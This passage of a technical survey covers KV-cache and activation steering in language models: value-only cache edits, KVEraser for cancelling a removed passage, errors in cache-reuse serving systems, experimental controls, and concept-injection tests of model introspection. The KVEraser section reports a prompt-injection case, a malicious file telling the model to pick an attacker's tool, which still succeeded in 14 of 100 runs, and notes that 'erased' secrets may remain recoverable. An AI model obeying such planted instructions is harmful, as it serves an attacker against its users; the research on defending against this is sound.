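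*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether a model's layers quickly turn an added vector into a larger change. The experiment added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a higher one, leaving the changes made in between. If the layers had quickly built on the vector, much of its effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest layers at which the vector could be subtracted with much of the effect remaining were 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

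*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest factor by which the experimenters could multiply a steering vector before the text became corrupted. This gives a rough test for build-up across tokens.

| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

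The limit was the same for steering each output token as for steering a single token, which suggests that errors did not accumulate. Steering the whole prompt was far more damaging. These limits are coarse and mark where text breaks down, so they could miss a more gradual loss of accuracy.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, also found that repeated steering need not ruin a long reply. To make Qwen3-1.7B check its work less often, he added a vector with the same norm as the residual stream vector at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. On GSM8K, this cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, by 3 to 7 points on competition mathematics, where full-strength steering also made the model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts.

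The fairest comparison uses the same vector and varies only how long it is applied. Zhu and Zhu (2026) did this in *One Token Can Be Enough* with four models and five tasks, starting at the last prompt token. Steering only that token often gave much of the control of steering throughout the reply, with less harm to the models' general abilities. It even affected how models formatted their final answers after long reasoning.

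This supports the practical part of Belitsky and colleagues' claim, though Zhu and Zhu edited the residual stream, not the cache. Fewer edits can do less damage even if repeated edits don't amplify one another. Repeated steering may also do harm by redirecting attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering that changes queries often moves attention away from the tokens a task depends on, and that the effect grows with steering strength. Editing a stored value doesn't change the queries at its own layer, but it can change those at higher layers.

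The first few words of a steered reply can sustain the behaviour even if the model stops reading the edited entry. In Belitsky and colleagues' published examples, unsteered replies open with "The correct answer is", which leaves little to reason about once the answer is named, while steered replies open with phrases such as "To understand why". *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found direct evidence that first words can have this effect, using a vector added only at the last layer. The vector mainly raised the probability of a particular first token, and adding that token to the prompt reproduced a substantial part of the gain in accuracy. To measure what the cache contributes later on, an experimenter would have to give the steered and unsteered runs the same opening words, as Huang and Liu did with the shared digit.

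Cache steering, which makes one edit, takes less time than activation steering, which makes an edit at every step. On an H100 processor, generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without cache steering and about 15 with activation steering. Adding a vector takes very little computation, so much of the difference may come from the software that interrupts the model at each step.

### Values without keys

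Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, steered caches toward more careful programming. He wrote 30 pairs of code examples with matching structure and variable names, one version with error handling and the other without it. He then computed a cache for each version and added their difference to the cache of a new prompt. When he changed both keys and values at a strength of 1.0, only 27% of the outputs were syntactically valid. He therefore left the keys alone:

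V* = V + α · (V_good − V_bad)

K* = K

When the vectors were added only to the values, all outputs stayed valid at the same strength. Pustovit counted defensive programming patterns in the answers to 15 coding tasks, with a maximum score of 9 per task. The average score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 in Qwen3-8B at α = 2.0, and from 1.47 to 2.47 in Llama 3.1 8B at α = 1.5. Giving the models the examples as text raised the averages further, to 3.67 and 3.80. Qwen's range of usable strengths was also narrow, since only 20% of its outputs were valid at α = 3.0.

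| Layers steered | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| First third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |

Steering only the middle third of the layers reproduced the whole effect in Qwen. Pustovit reports 92% for Llama, but that is the ratio of the two scores. As a share of the gain over the unsteered model, the figure is 80%. Steering only the first third produced 45% of the gain in Qwen, so the middle layers are sufficient for the effect, but other layers can also contribute.

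Pustovit made a second vector for documentation, such as comments and type hints. It was almost at right angles to the vector for defensive code in both models, but the two vectors' effects overlapped. In Qwen, each vector raised its own kind of pattern more than the other vector did, but the defensive-code vector also raised the documentation score from 0 to 1.00. In Llama, the defensive-code vector gave a documentation score of 3.80, slightly above the 3.53 from the documentation vector, and both vectors raised defensive patterns by the same amount.

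Strong steering can also make it harder for the model to use other information in the cache. Pustovit put the passages needed for 200 questions in Qwen's cache and added a vector for formal style to the middle layers. Accuracy was 72.5% without steering and 73.0% at α = 0.7, where replies became longer and a little more formal. At α = 2.0, the best setting for code, accuracy fell to 40.5%.

The two papers' apparent disagreement about editing keys may come from their use of different coefficients. Pustovit reports that editing keys destroys coherence, but gives a figure for a key coefficient of 1.0. In one series of tests, Belitsky and colleagues tried key coefficients up to 0.4 and got their best score, 56.4%, at 0.3. In their main experiments, they set the key coefficient to 0 for almost every combination of model and test. One exception was Qwen2-0.5B on CommonsenseQA, where they used 0.2.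 Nearly all their published gains therefore come from editing values alone.

Pustovit blames rotary position embedding, because adding a key difference taken from another position mixes incompatible rotations. In the usual version, the fastest pair of coordinates turns by one radian per token, so a shift of three tokens almost reverses its direction. Pustovit did not test this explanation. One could test it by undoing the rotations before subtracting the keys, then applying the rotation for the position being edited.

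Rotation alone does not easily explain why Pustovit's key vectors failed and Belitsky and colleagues' did not. In Belitsky and colleagues' pairs, the prompt with worked reasoning is longer than the one without, so their last tokens are at different positions, and the question being steered usually ends at yet another. Their key vectors should have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree than Pustovit's, which came from matched code examples. Three other differences could matter, though neither paper tested them.

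The first is the strength of the edit. Adding a vector δ to a key with coefficient c multiplies the key's attention weight, before normalisation, by exp(c · q·δ/√d), where q is the query. If q·δ/√d is 3, a coefficient of 0.3 multiplies the weight by about 2.5, but a coefficient of 1 multiplies it by about 20. Editing values has no such exponential effect. The number of edited entries may also matter, since Belitsky and colleagues changed one position and Pustovit's formula applies to the whole cache. Torop and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to every key would change nothing, because softmax cancels a shift common to all scores, but their proof does not cover rotation, and Pustovit's differences can vary across positions. Finally, a single misplaced symbol can make code invalid, whereas a multiple-choice answer can still be correct when some of the text is damaged.

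Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, also edit only values, but they rescale the existing values. Their prompts contain a system instruction and a user instruction that conflict, for instance about which language to use. In attention heads where the user instruction contributes more to the first output token than the system instruction does, they enlarge the stored values of the system instruction and shrink those of the user instruction. Rescaling a head's values changes each instruction's contribution without altering that head's attention weights. In one set of conflicts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction 6.8% of the time before the edit and 83.5% afterwards.

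### A working direction and a stored behaviour

A steering vector that works shows that later tokens respond to that direction at that place in the cache. The style experiment is good evidence of this, since five vectors added at the same position produced different kinds of text. Successful steering does not show that the model normally stores its tendency to reason there, or that it reads that entry when it reasons without steering.

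One reason is the size of the edits. A value coefficient of 6 adds six times the average difference between prompts with and without reasoning, which may lie well outside anything the model computes from text. Pustovit says that no text could produce his steered caches. Edits outside the normal range can have effects that values within it don't, as with Che and Li's feature for unfamiliar names, which changed behaviour only when pushed beyond its normal range. Huang and Liu's neuron edit, by contrast, was only a quarter of the typical difference between two natural prompts.

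An edited entry can also imitate something that isn't in the prompt at all. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can give a head exactly the output it would have had if the prompt had contained an extra token. Let the existing entry have value v₁ and weight w₁ before normalisation, and let the extra one have v₂ and w₂. A single entry can replace both if its weight and value are

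w = w₁ + w₂

v = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

If two entries have weights of 1 and 3 and values of 0 and 4, the single entry that replaces them has a weight of 4 and a value of 3. In the proof, the key and value both come from one edited residual stream vector, so some direction must change the key's score without changing the value. A direct cache edit can set the key and value separately. The replacement matches the original entries exactly for one query and a certain family of others, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from it. A steering vector might therefore work much like an added instruction to reason step by step, wherever the model stores its own tendency to do so.

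To show that the model uses the direction, an experimenter would have to remove it from a run that already shows the behaviour. GSM8K would suit this test because the models write out their reasoning there without steering. The experimenter could cancel the component along Sᵛ in the last prompt token's entry and check whether the reasoning becomes shorter. If it did not, other entries might still hold the same information, as in the OR gate described earlier. Neither Belitsky and colleagues nor Pustovit reports such a test.

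### Learned replacements for a removed span

An experimenter can also train a network to write the new entries instead of averaging differences. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this to make a model behave as if a passage had never been in its prompt. Later entries still reflect the passage, and recomputing them is slow when a long text follows. KVEraser leaves them unchanged and replaces the keys and values at the passage's own positions with learned ones meant to cancel the remaining influence.

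Suppose the stale downstream entries contribute 3 to a head's output, and recomputed entries would contribute 1. The replacement entries then have to contribute −2 to bring the total to 1. In a real head, the replacement entries also change the attention weights on all the other entries, so this cancellation is only a guide to what the training should achieve. Li and colleagues do not impose it directly.

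The network that writes the entries is a copy of the language model with a small trainable addition, about 0.6% of the model's size. It sees the passage and the cache of everything before it, but not the later text or the question. For each training example, the original model first produces an answer a from the prompt without the passage. Training then adjusts the small addition to minimise

L = −Σ log p(aₜ | edited cache, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

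while the model that answers stays fixed. The first stage used 80,000 examples built from Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues searched for a passage related to the article's first sentence, inserted it at a random point, and had the model quote the text next to a given phrase. A second stage of about 11,500 examples covered the tasks below.

In the simplest task, a long text gives two numbers for the same key, and the experimenters remove the first number. In the other tasks, the model answers questions about documents that contain a misleading passage of 100 tokens. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were exactly correct.

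| Method | Two numbers, 1,000 tokens | Two numbers, 32,000 tokens | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute all later entries | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KVEraser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Recompute the next 15% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Delete the entries and close the gap | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

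Recomputation scores 1.00 on the three document tests because Li and colleagues kept only questions that Llama answered correctly without the misleading passage. KVEraser comes close to that score, but simple deletion already repairs most answers in these tests. In the first task, deletion scores near zero, but the model often gave the remaining number together with other, irrelevant ones, so a wrong answer does not mean that the removed number had survived.

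With KVEraser, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 728 of 822 document questions. In about half of the 94 failures, the answer still came from the removed passage. In another test, the removed passage was a malicious file with instructions to choose the wrong software tool. The model chose the right tool in 86 of 100 cases and the attacker's tool in the other 14. Recomputation did better on these tests, but its total time was 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser's on the document questions and 10.7 times as long on the choice of tools.

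The method handled passages much longer than those it was trained on. An earlier version, trained on passages of up to 100 tokens, scored 0.80 at that length and 0.78 at 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tested only one continuous passage at a time, and someone had to identify the passage first.

KVEraser changes how the model uses the downstream entries but removes nothing from them. Cai and Cai's probes could read omitted values from retained entries even when the model failed to use those values, so a probe might still recover parts of an "erased" passage. Such recovery would matter little for a misleading search result, but a good deal for a password or medical record.

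## Errors that cache edits introduce, as seen in systems that reuse caches

Most of the edits described so far leave the model with a cache that no single text would have produced. Serving systems, the software that runs a model for many users, routinely create such caches to save time. They process a document or set of instructions once, keep the entries, and insert them into later prompts. Engineers can measure how much this unintentionally distorts answers by comparing the result with an ordinary prefill of the same text.

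Reuse is exact only under the conditions set out in *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), a design for storing an assistant's past conversations as caches. The saved text must be the start of the new prompt, token for token. The weights, attention masks and rotary settings must be the same, and position numbers must continue from where the saved text ended. Pustovit tested such reuse on 700 questions about retrieved paragraphs, and every answer was identical to the one from the full text. The errors below arise when a system breaks one of these conditions.

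### Entries at the wrong position

Moving an entry to another position requires correcting its key. Undoing the old rotation R(p) leaves W_K · h, and applying the rotation for the new position p′ gives

K′ = R(p′) R(p)⁻¹ K = R(p′ − p) K

The second form holds because successive rotations of the same coordinates add up. In an example from *KVBoost* (2026), moving a key from position 50 to position 1,050 means rotating it by another 1,000 positions. CacheTune, the system in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026), gets the same result by storing keys unrotated and rotating them when it inserts them into a prompt.

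Skipping this step damages some parts of a key much more than others. With the frequencies given in *InfoFlow KV* (2026), pair i of a key with d numbers turns by 10000^(−2i/d) radians per token. For d = 128, the first pair turns by 1 radian per token and the last by about 0.000115. If the key is 1,000 positions out of place, the first pair is off by 159 full turns plus 56 degrees, so its direction is effectively arbitrary. The last pair is off by less than 7 degrees, so the key may still match some of the right queries.

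Errors arise when one cache combines entries that have been shifted by different amounts. Shifting the whole cache and all later queries by the same amount would change nothing, because position affects attention scores only through the distances between tokens. Li processed a user's profile on its own and moved its entries to a place just before the question. The model's decision matched that of a full prefill in 78% of cases when the keys were rotated for their new positions, and in 18% when they kept their old rotation.

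Pustovit joined two caches that both started at position 0, so the fifth token of one text appeared to be as far from the question as the fifth token of the other. Qwen3-8B answered 78.0% of 200 questions correctly, compared with 84.0% after a single pass over both texts. When the model processed the second text after the first, at the positions that followed, it scored 84.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate position, because the second text's tokens could also attend to the first text. Li's control changed only the rotation, so it is better evidence of what a position error does.

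### Missing context

Even with the right rotation, more than a fifth of the decisions in Li's test differed from those of a full prefill. *RelaxKV* (2026) removes position as a source of error by computing each chunk of text separately at its final position. The joined cache is still only approximate, because the tokens in each chunk could not attend to earlier chunks.

*Kamera* (2026) defines what is missing. For two chunks A and B,

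Δ = KV(B | A) − KV(B | ∅)

where KV(B | A) stands for B's entries when the model has processed A first, and KV(B | ∅) for its entries when the model has processed B alone. Joining the two caches adds no error of its own. A head that attends to both chunks outputs

o = (1 − μ) o_B + μ o_A

where o_A and o_B are the outputs it would get from each chunk alone and μ is the share of its attention that goes to A. An ordinary cache obeys the same formula. A check with a mask supports this account. Processing both chunks in one pass, while the mask stopped B's tokens from attending to A, reproduced the loss with every token in its proper place.

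*Kamera* concludes that reuse loses nothing when a question needs only one chunk. That may be slightly too strong, because B's entries above the first layer differ by Δ whatever the question is. The answer to such a question could therefore change, though probably not by much.

For a single head, *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) splits the error at a token into two parts:

o_full − o_reuse = α (o_cross − o_own) + (o_own − o_reuse)

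Reusing a chunk's cache introduces an error with two parts. The first is missing context. In a full prefill, a token in the chunk would give a share α of its attention to earlier chunks and receive o_cross from them. It would give the rest to its own chunk and the shared start of the prompt, and receive o_own. The missing context is therefore α(o_cross − o_own), which is 0.3 if α is 0.3, o_cross is 2 and o_own is 1. A chunk misses more of its context when more chunks precede it. The second part of the error arises because the model encoded the chunk too close to the start of the prompt.

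Some of the error is concentrated where two texts meet. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li compared the next-token scores after inserting a separately processed profile with those from a full prefill. Their cosine similarity was 0.94, and recomputing one token at the start of the profile raised it to 0.994. Li attributes this to the profile's first tokens, which would have attended to the missing text. Another cause may be that models often give the first token of a text a great deal of attention regardless of its content, and a chunk processed alone brings a second such token into the middle of the prompt. Gu, Huang and colleagues note in *Request Order Matters* (2026) that EPIC, another reuse system, recomputes the first few tokens of every chunk to suppress this effect.

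A repair at the boundary can't restore a connection between facts deeper inside the chunks. In one of Li's tests, one line of a profile named the setting that governs a request, and another line gave that setting's value. When both lines were in the same chunk, Llama 3.1 8B's decision agreed with a full prefill in 76% of 80 cases. When the boundary fell between them, agreement dropped to 46%. The model had processed the second chunk without the first, so the second chunk's cache entries could not combine the two facts. Splitting a pair of independent facts caused a drop of only 4 percentage points, although Li measured that in a different model, Mistral 7B.

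Many questions can be answered without such a connection. Li also tested 1,540 questions about long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, with the conversation processed separately from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of that with a full prefill in three Qwen3 models and fell by 2.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

Replacing one chunk's entries with correct ones does not necessarily help if the other chunks' entries stay the same. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* tested this on the chunk that a question was about. Entries from a full prefill helped significantly in only three settings, all with Mistral 7B. Correct entries did little good unless the model had computed them from the same cache they joined. Entries recomputed from the reused cache met that condition, even though their median relative distance from the full-prefill entries was 0.23 to 0.30, down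 from 0.34 to 0.45 before the repair.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Mao and colleagues, in which copying eight entries restored most of an answer and recomputing eight restored almost none of it. The difference may be due to the tasks. Mao and colleagues chose positions that already held the result, so the final token could read it directly. A question that requires combining one chunk with others may depend more on whether their entries are compatible.

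### Drift after an edit

When someone replaces a passage in the middle of a prompt, the cached entries after it become out of date, especially those closest to the edit. Yang and colleagues compared such entries with those from a full prefill of the new text in Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.3 70B. Stored values had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.75 just after the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the text. Keys, after their rotation was corrected, had similarities of 0.90 to 0.94 and 0.994 to 0.997 at the same places. Correcting the rotation thus removes most of the error due to position but not the error due to changed content.

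Even slight drift in a cache entry can matter if later tokens attend to it strongly. Yang and colleagues recomputed the blocks with large drift, plus a fixed number of others chosen in different ways. The table shows how often the model's continuation exactly matched the one from a full prefill.

| Model | Drifted blocks only | With random blocks added | With high-attention blocks added |
|---|---|---|---|
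| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 81% | 95% |
| GLM-4-9B | 86% | 89% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 89% | 97% |

The high-attention blocks were deep in the text, where drift was small. Adding the same number of blocks close to the edit hardly helped. A researcher who looks for important entries by measuring how much each changed could therefore miss the ones that determine the answer.

Leaving all the old entries in place did far more damage. Yang and colleagues compared their repaired caches with direct reuse on nine combinations of model and question set, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers. The repaired caches scored 6.85 to 88.99 points higher. In a few cases they also scored higher than a full prefill, by 9.0 points for GLM-4-9B on one set. Yang and colleagues note that the edits had replaced longer passages with summaries, and that the old entries may have preserved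 evidence the summaries left out. A full prefill produces the answer that follows from the new text alone, which isn't always the most accurate one.

### Repairs and request order

CacheBlend, an earlier reuse system, chooses which tokens to recompute by how much their keys have changed. Gu and colleagues describe the rule as implemented in the LMCache software. At one layer, it gives token i the score

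dᵢ = ‖Kᵢ(current) − Kᵢ(cached)‖²

It then recomputes the highest-scoring tokens at every later layer, without ranking them again. A rule of this kind reached a success rate of only 0.13 in Li's test of edited fields.

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated assistant that follows share prices, headlines and company filings. Each prompt gave Qwen3-8B 84 short documents and asked it to copy certain fields from one of them. For the next prompt, the system dropped the oldest document and added a new one, so the other 83 moved forward and had different text before them. The system reused their cached entries and recomputed 5% of the tokens. They ran the same prompts in five orders (chronological, reversed and three random). Each run started with an empty cache and kept its entries from one prompt to the next.

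With CacheBlend's rule, answers to the same prompt differed in 69.0% of comparisons between two orders. Recomputing whole documents, with the same total number of tokens, reduced this to 26.1%. Repeating the chronological run reproduced every answer exactly, so random variation in the software can't account for the differences.

When the order was chronological, CacheBlend's rule and the whole-document method matched the answers from a full prefill about equally often, in 86.8% and 85.4% of cases. In the other four orders, CacheBlend's rule matched them in 19.8% to 41.5% of cases, and the whole-document method in 54.3% to 91.7%. When Gu and colleagues emptied the cache before each of 500 prompts, the two methods again matched them about equally often (94.0% and 92.6%).

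They then compared more ways of choosing the 5%, using one random order.

| Tokens recomputed | Separate stretches (median) | Share of the key change in these tokens | Answers matching a full prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose keys had changed most | 180.5 | 99.7% | 38.6% |
| One unbroken stretch | 1 | 6.1% | 92.8% |
| Documents chosen at random | 6 | 4.8% | 89.4% |

The rule that repaired nearly all of the measured change did worst by far. The study shows that recomputing unbroken stretches works better, in line with the results of Mao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, but does not establish why. Scattered repairs may do worse because they leave many documents with a mix of old and new entries. The roughly 387 recomputed tokens came in about 180 pieces, an average of two per document. Recomputing a single stretch leaves most documents out of date but internally consistent, and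 copying a field from one document requires little information from the others.

### Small differences and changed answers

Exact reuse also requires the same weights. *Positions Are Not Facts* reports a test in which one version of a model filled the cache and a closely related version answered from it. Both versions split the text into identical tokens, so only the weights that computed the cache differed. Qwen3-8B answered 202 of 240 questions correctly (84.2%) from its own cache and 183 (76.2%) from the cache of its base version, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. The first token of the answers was the same with either cache, so a test that compared only first tokens would have found no difference.

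A model can also answer more accurately from another model's cache than from its own. Qwen3.8-27B answered 174 questions correctly from its own cache and 199 from the cache of the older Qwen3.6-27B. Masking the outdated record removed this gain, so the edit affected the two caches differently.

Li found larger differences in long replies. With a reused cache, next-token scores had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 to those from a full prefill of the same tokens. But the written reasoning agreed in only 31% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. The final answers were about as accurate.

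The model can choose a different token even when its scores before and after a cache edit have a high cosine similarity. Suppose two candidate tokens score 10.0 and 9.9, and a small error swaps their scores. The cosine similarity between the two pairs of scores is 0.99995, but the model now picks the other token. At least one such change becomes likely over a long reply. If each token had an independent 99.5% chance of staying the same, a 250-token reply would remain unchanged only about 29% of the time.

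Conversely, as Huang and Liu's swaps showed, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that later tokens don't read an edited entry. When Li divided a profile into up to 16 separately processed blocks, Qwen3-4B made the same decisions throughout, even though the cosine similarity of its scores fell from 0.998 to 0.953.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. In the random order, CacheBlend's rule led to a different answer from a full prefill in 61% of cases. The model had computed every entry from genuine documents, so the changes came from combining the entries. A researcher who made a similar swap could easily mistake the new answer for proof that the swapped entries normally hold the old one.

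The direction of the change helps tell these cases apart. General damage to a cache is not particularly likely to produce the donor's answer. In Cai and Cai's register test, all of Qwen3-8B's answers that differed followed the omitted value, which damage alone would be unlikely to produce.

### Edits that miss or spread

In models where several query heads share one key and value, changing a stored entry affects every head in the group. This is not a problem when moving whole passages, and Li's method worked in such models without changes. But an experimenter who wants to test a single query head has to change that head's output instead, as Huang and Liu did with head 26.

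Other models use sliding-window layers, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens and the software may discard older entries. In these layers, editing an entry outside the window has no direct effect on later tokens, even if a full-attention layer still reads the same position. Li's method first failed in Gemma models because the cache for the windowed layers was cut short. Keeping all entries and using the attention mask to enforce the window brought agreement with full recomputation to 0.93–0.94. For a moved passage longer than the window, cosine similarity was still only about 0.89.

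DeepSeek-V2 models store a compressed vector for each token and rebuild both keys and values from it, with a small separate part that carries the rotation. Li moved passages by rotating only that part, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite then made the same decisions as after a full prefill. Changing the compressed vector alters both the key and the value, so there is no direct way to swap just one of them in the stored cache. In DeepSeek-V4, an entry can combine several tokens, so an edit aimed at one token also affects its neighbours. Li analysed this case but did not test it.

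Recurrent layers, which keep the running summary in Qwen3.8-27B, update a state of fixed size at every token, in simplified form

sₜ = a · sₜ₋₁ + b · xₜ

where xₜ is the new token's input and a and b set how much the layer keeps and adds. Once the model has processed a fact, its contribution is mixed into s, and there is no position to mask or overwrite. Falcon-H1 combines such layers with attention. According to Li, its attention entries can be moved, but its recurrent layers have to process the text again. Kfir and Kfir likewise count this state separately when they estimate the storage that a hybrid model needs.

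### Controls for a cache experiment

A self-swap, which replaces entries with identical copies as Huang and Liu did, should leave the output unchanged. But Kfir and Kfir note that software on real processors can produce slightly different numbers for the same input, for example depending on which requests it handles together. Running the unedited prompt several times shows the size of these differences. Effects of about that size are not evidence about the edited entries.

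The edited run also needs a full prefill of exactly the same tokens as a reference. Formatting mistakes can easily change the tokens, and the resulting loss of accuracy could look like an effect of the cache. When Pustovit saved paragraphs without the markers that a chat model expects around a message, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.2% in Qwen3-8B and from 61.5% to 56.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, formatting the two halves of a prompt separately inserted a second start marker, which lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. Leftovers from earlier prompts could also look like effects of the cache, so each run should start with an empty cache.

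Whenever entries move, their keys need the rotary correction. With it, moving entries did little harm in the MQuAKE histories.

A comparison edit should match the real one in size, which can be measured in several ways. The methods that Gu and colleagues compared all recomputed the same number of tokens, but those tokens accounted for between 4.8% and 99.7% of the change in the keys, depending on the method. An experimenter can match the number of entries, the length of the added vectors and the attention the entries receive, and should report which of these differ.

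Editing the same number of randomly chosen positions shows whether any comparable edit would have had the same effect. One set of control positions is not enough, as a test in *Positions Are Not Facts* shows. A history contained a neutral note that repeated the same text, and the question was about an unrelated record. With nothing masked, Llama 3.2 3B answered 146 of 240 questions correctly. Masking 31 tokens of the note left the score at 146, but masking the same 31 tokens 84 positions earlier reduced it to 8. Five other models answered all 240 correctly with either mask. Llama answered all 240 correctly with the earlier mask when the question named the relevant sentence or when the prompt no longer allowed "UNKNOWN" as an answer. If the earlier tokens had been the only control, masking a record that the model needed could have looked harmless by comparison.

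## Asking a model about a concept planted in its cache

Steering vectors change what a model writes, and experimenters have also used them to test whether a model can report a change in its own activations. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a vector that represents a known concept, such as bread, to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The experimenter can check the answer because they know whether a concept was injected and which one.

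### Injection that continues during the answer

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for a word, he recorded the residual stream after the request "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average over other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector at one layer while the model answered.

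Another language model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Requiring the report to come first excludes replies in which the model could have noticed the concept in its own earlier words. In one such reply, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way up the model. No production model reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

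A model might report a detection only because that answer lets it go on to talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that told the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers.

The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply. It changed the cache entries of those tokens, but it also changed the residual stream at the token where the model chose its answer. The test therefore can't show whether the answer depended on anything stored in the cache.

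### Injection limited to the first turn

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated the two routes in *Latent Introspection*. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, and planted one concept at a time in the first turn of a conversation. This turn contained a user message explaining the experiment and a short reply that the researchers had written in advance. In the second turn, the user asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The researchers began the second reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

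The experimenters edit the cache indirectly, by changing the residual stream, whereas cache steering changes the stored keys and values directly. During prefill on the first turn, they add the concept's vector at layers 21 to 42, which changes that turn's cache entries from the start of the steered range up to the top layer. They remove the vector before the model processes the second turn, so the injection can affect the question and the answer only through the first turn's stored entries.

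This design rules out two explanations that are possible in other tests. The model can't infer the injection from text it wrote under steering, because the text is the same in runs with and without an injection. It also can't be responding to an ongoing disturbance at the answer token. The user message states that a concept has been injected, which is false in the control runs, but this can't explain a difference between the runs because the same sentence appears in both.

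So the experiment resembles a full transfer between two runs with the same text. It does not show what kind of process turns the difference in the cache into a "yes".

### Effects of the prompt

When the prompt described the injection correctly but gave no further information, the model almost always answered "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first user message, containing an argument that language models can introspect, an explanation of how keys and values carry information between tokens, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The figures below are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. The last column is approximate because it is calculated as if each average were a single probability.

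| Added document | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4 nats |
| Explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 4.4 nats |

The planted concept had a far larger effect with the document present, so the document did more than make the model more likely to say "yes". If it had only raised the log odds of "yes" by a fixed amount, the injection would still have added about 0.4 nats, and the probability would have gone from 0.8% to about 1.2%.

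The 39.9% figure is an average probability of one word, so it isn't comparable with the 20% success rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which was measured on written replies that also had to name the right concept.

The document is part of the first turn, so the model processes it under steering, which adds several hundred altered entries to the cache. To check whether the amount of text mattered, the experimenters replaced the document with meaningless filler of the same length. They also tried a poetic text about salience, a cheerful text about gardening and a history of introspection in human psychology. They combined all six options, including no document, with four descriptions of the intervention, giving 24 conditions. Accuracy is the average of the probability that the model answers "yes" with an injection and the probability that it answers "no" without one, so chance is 50%.

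| Description in the prompt | No document | Explanatory document | Best result with another document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept is injected into activations (true) | 50% | 70% | 57% |
| The weights are fine-tuned toward a concept (false) | about 52% | 84% | 61% |
| A concept becomes more salient, by unstated means | 68% | between 72% and 84% | 84%, with filler |

With the first two descriptions, filler had only a minor effect, so the benefit of the explanatory document did not come from the added length. With the third, filler gave the best result of all. The fourth description referred to concepts "echoing" and gave no mechanism.

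With the explanatory document included, the model was more accurate when given the false description of the intervention than when given the true one. Its "yes" therefore does not depend on recognising that someone changed its activations rather than its weights. In the third description, the model is asked whether some concept "seems particularly salient". It might answer "yes" because the planted concept is prominent, without registering any intervention, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge.

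Smaller versions of the experiment on two 80-layer models gave different patterns. With the correct description, Qwen2.5-72B reached 55% accuracy with no document and 79% to 94% with any document, including 88.6% with the explanatory one. But the same explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the model then said "yes" in 97% of cases without an injection.

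### Naming the planted concept

A "yes" contains no information about which concept the experimenters planted. In a separate test, they gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, with "no injection" as a tenth option, and asked for a number. They shuffled the list five times and averaged the results, so a preference for a certain digit could not produce the right answers. They then left out the "no injection" option and calculated the mutual information between the planted concept and the model's choice:

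I = H(choice) − H(choice | planted concept)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With nine equally common concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and choices unrelated to the planted concept would give 0. The best of the 24 conditions gave 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely candidates to about three. With the correct description of the injection, the result was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document.

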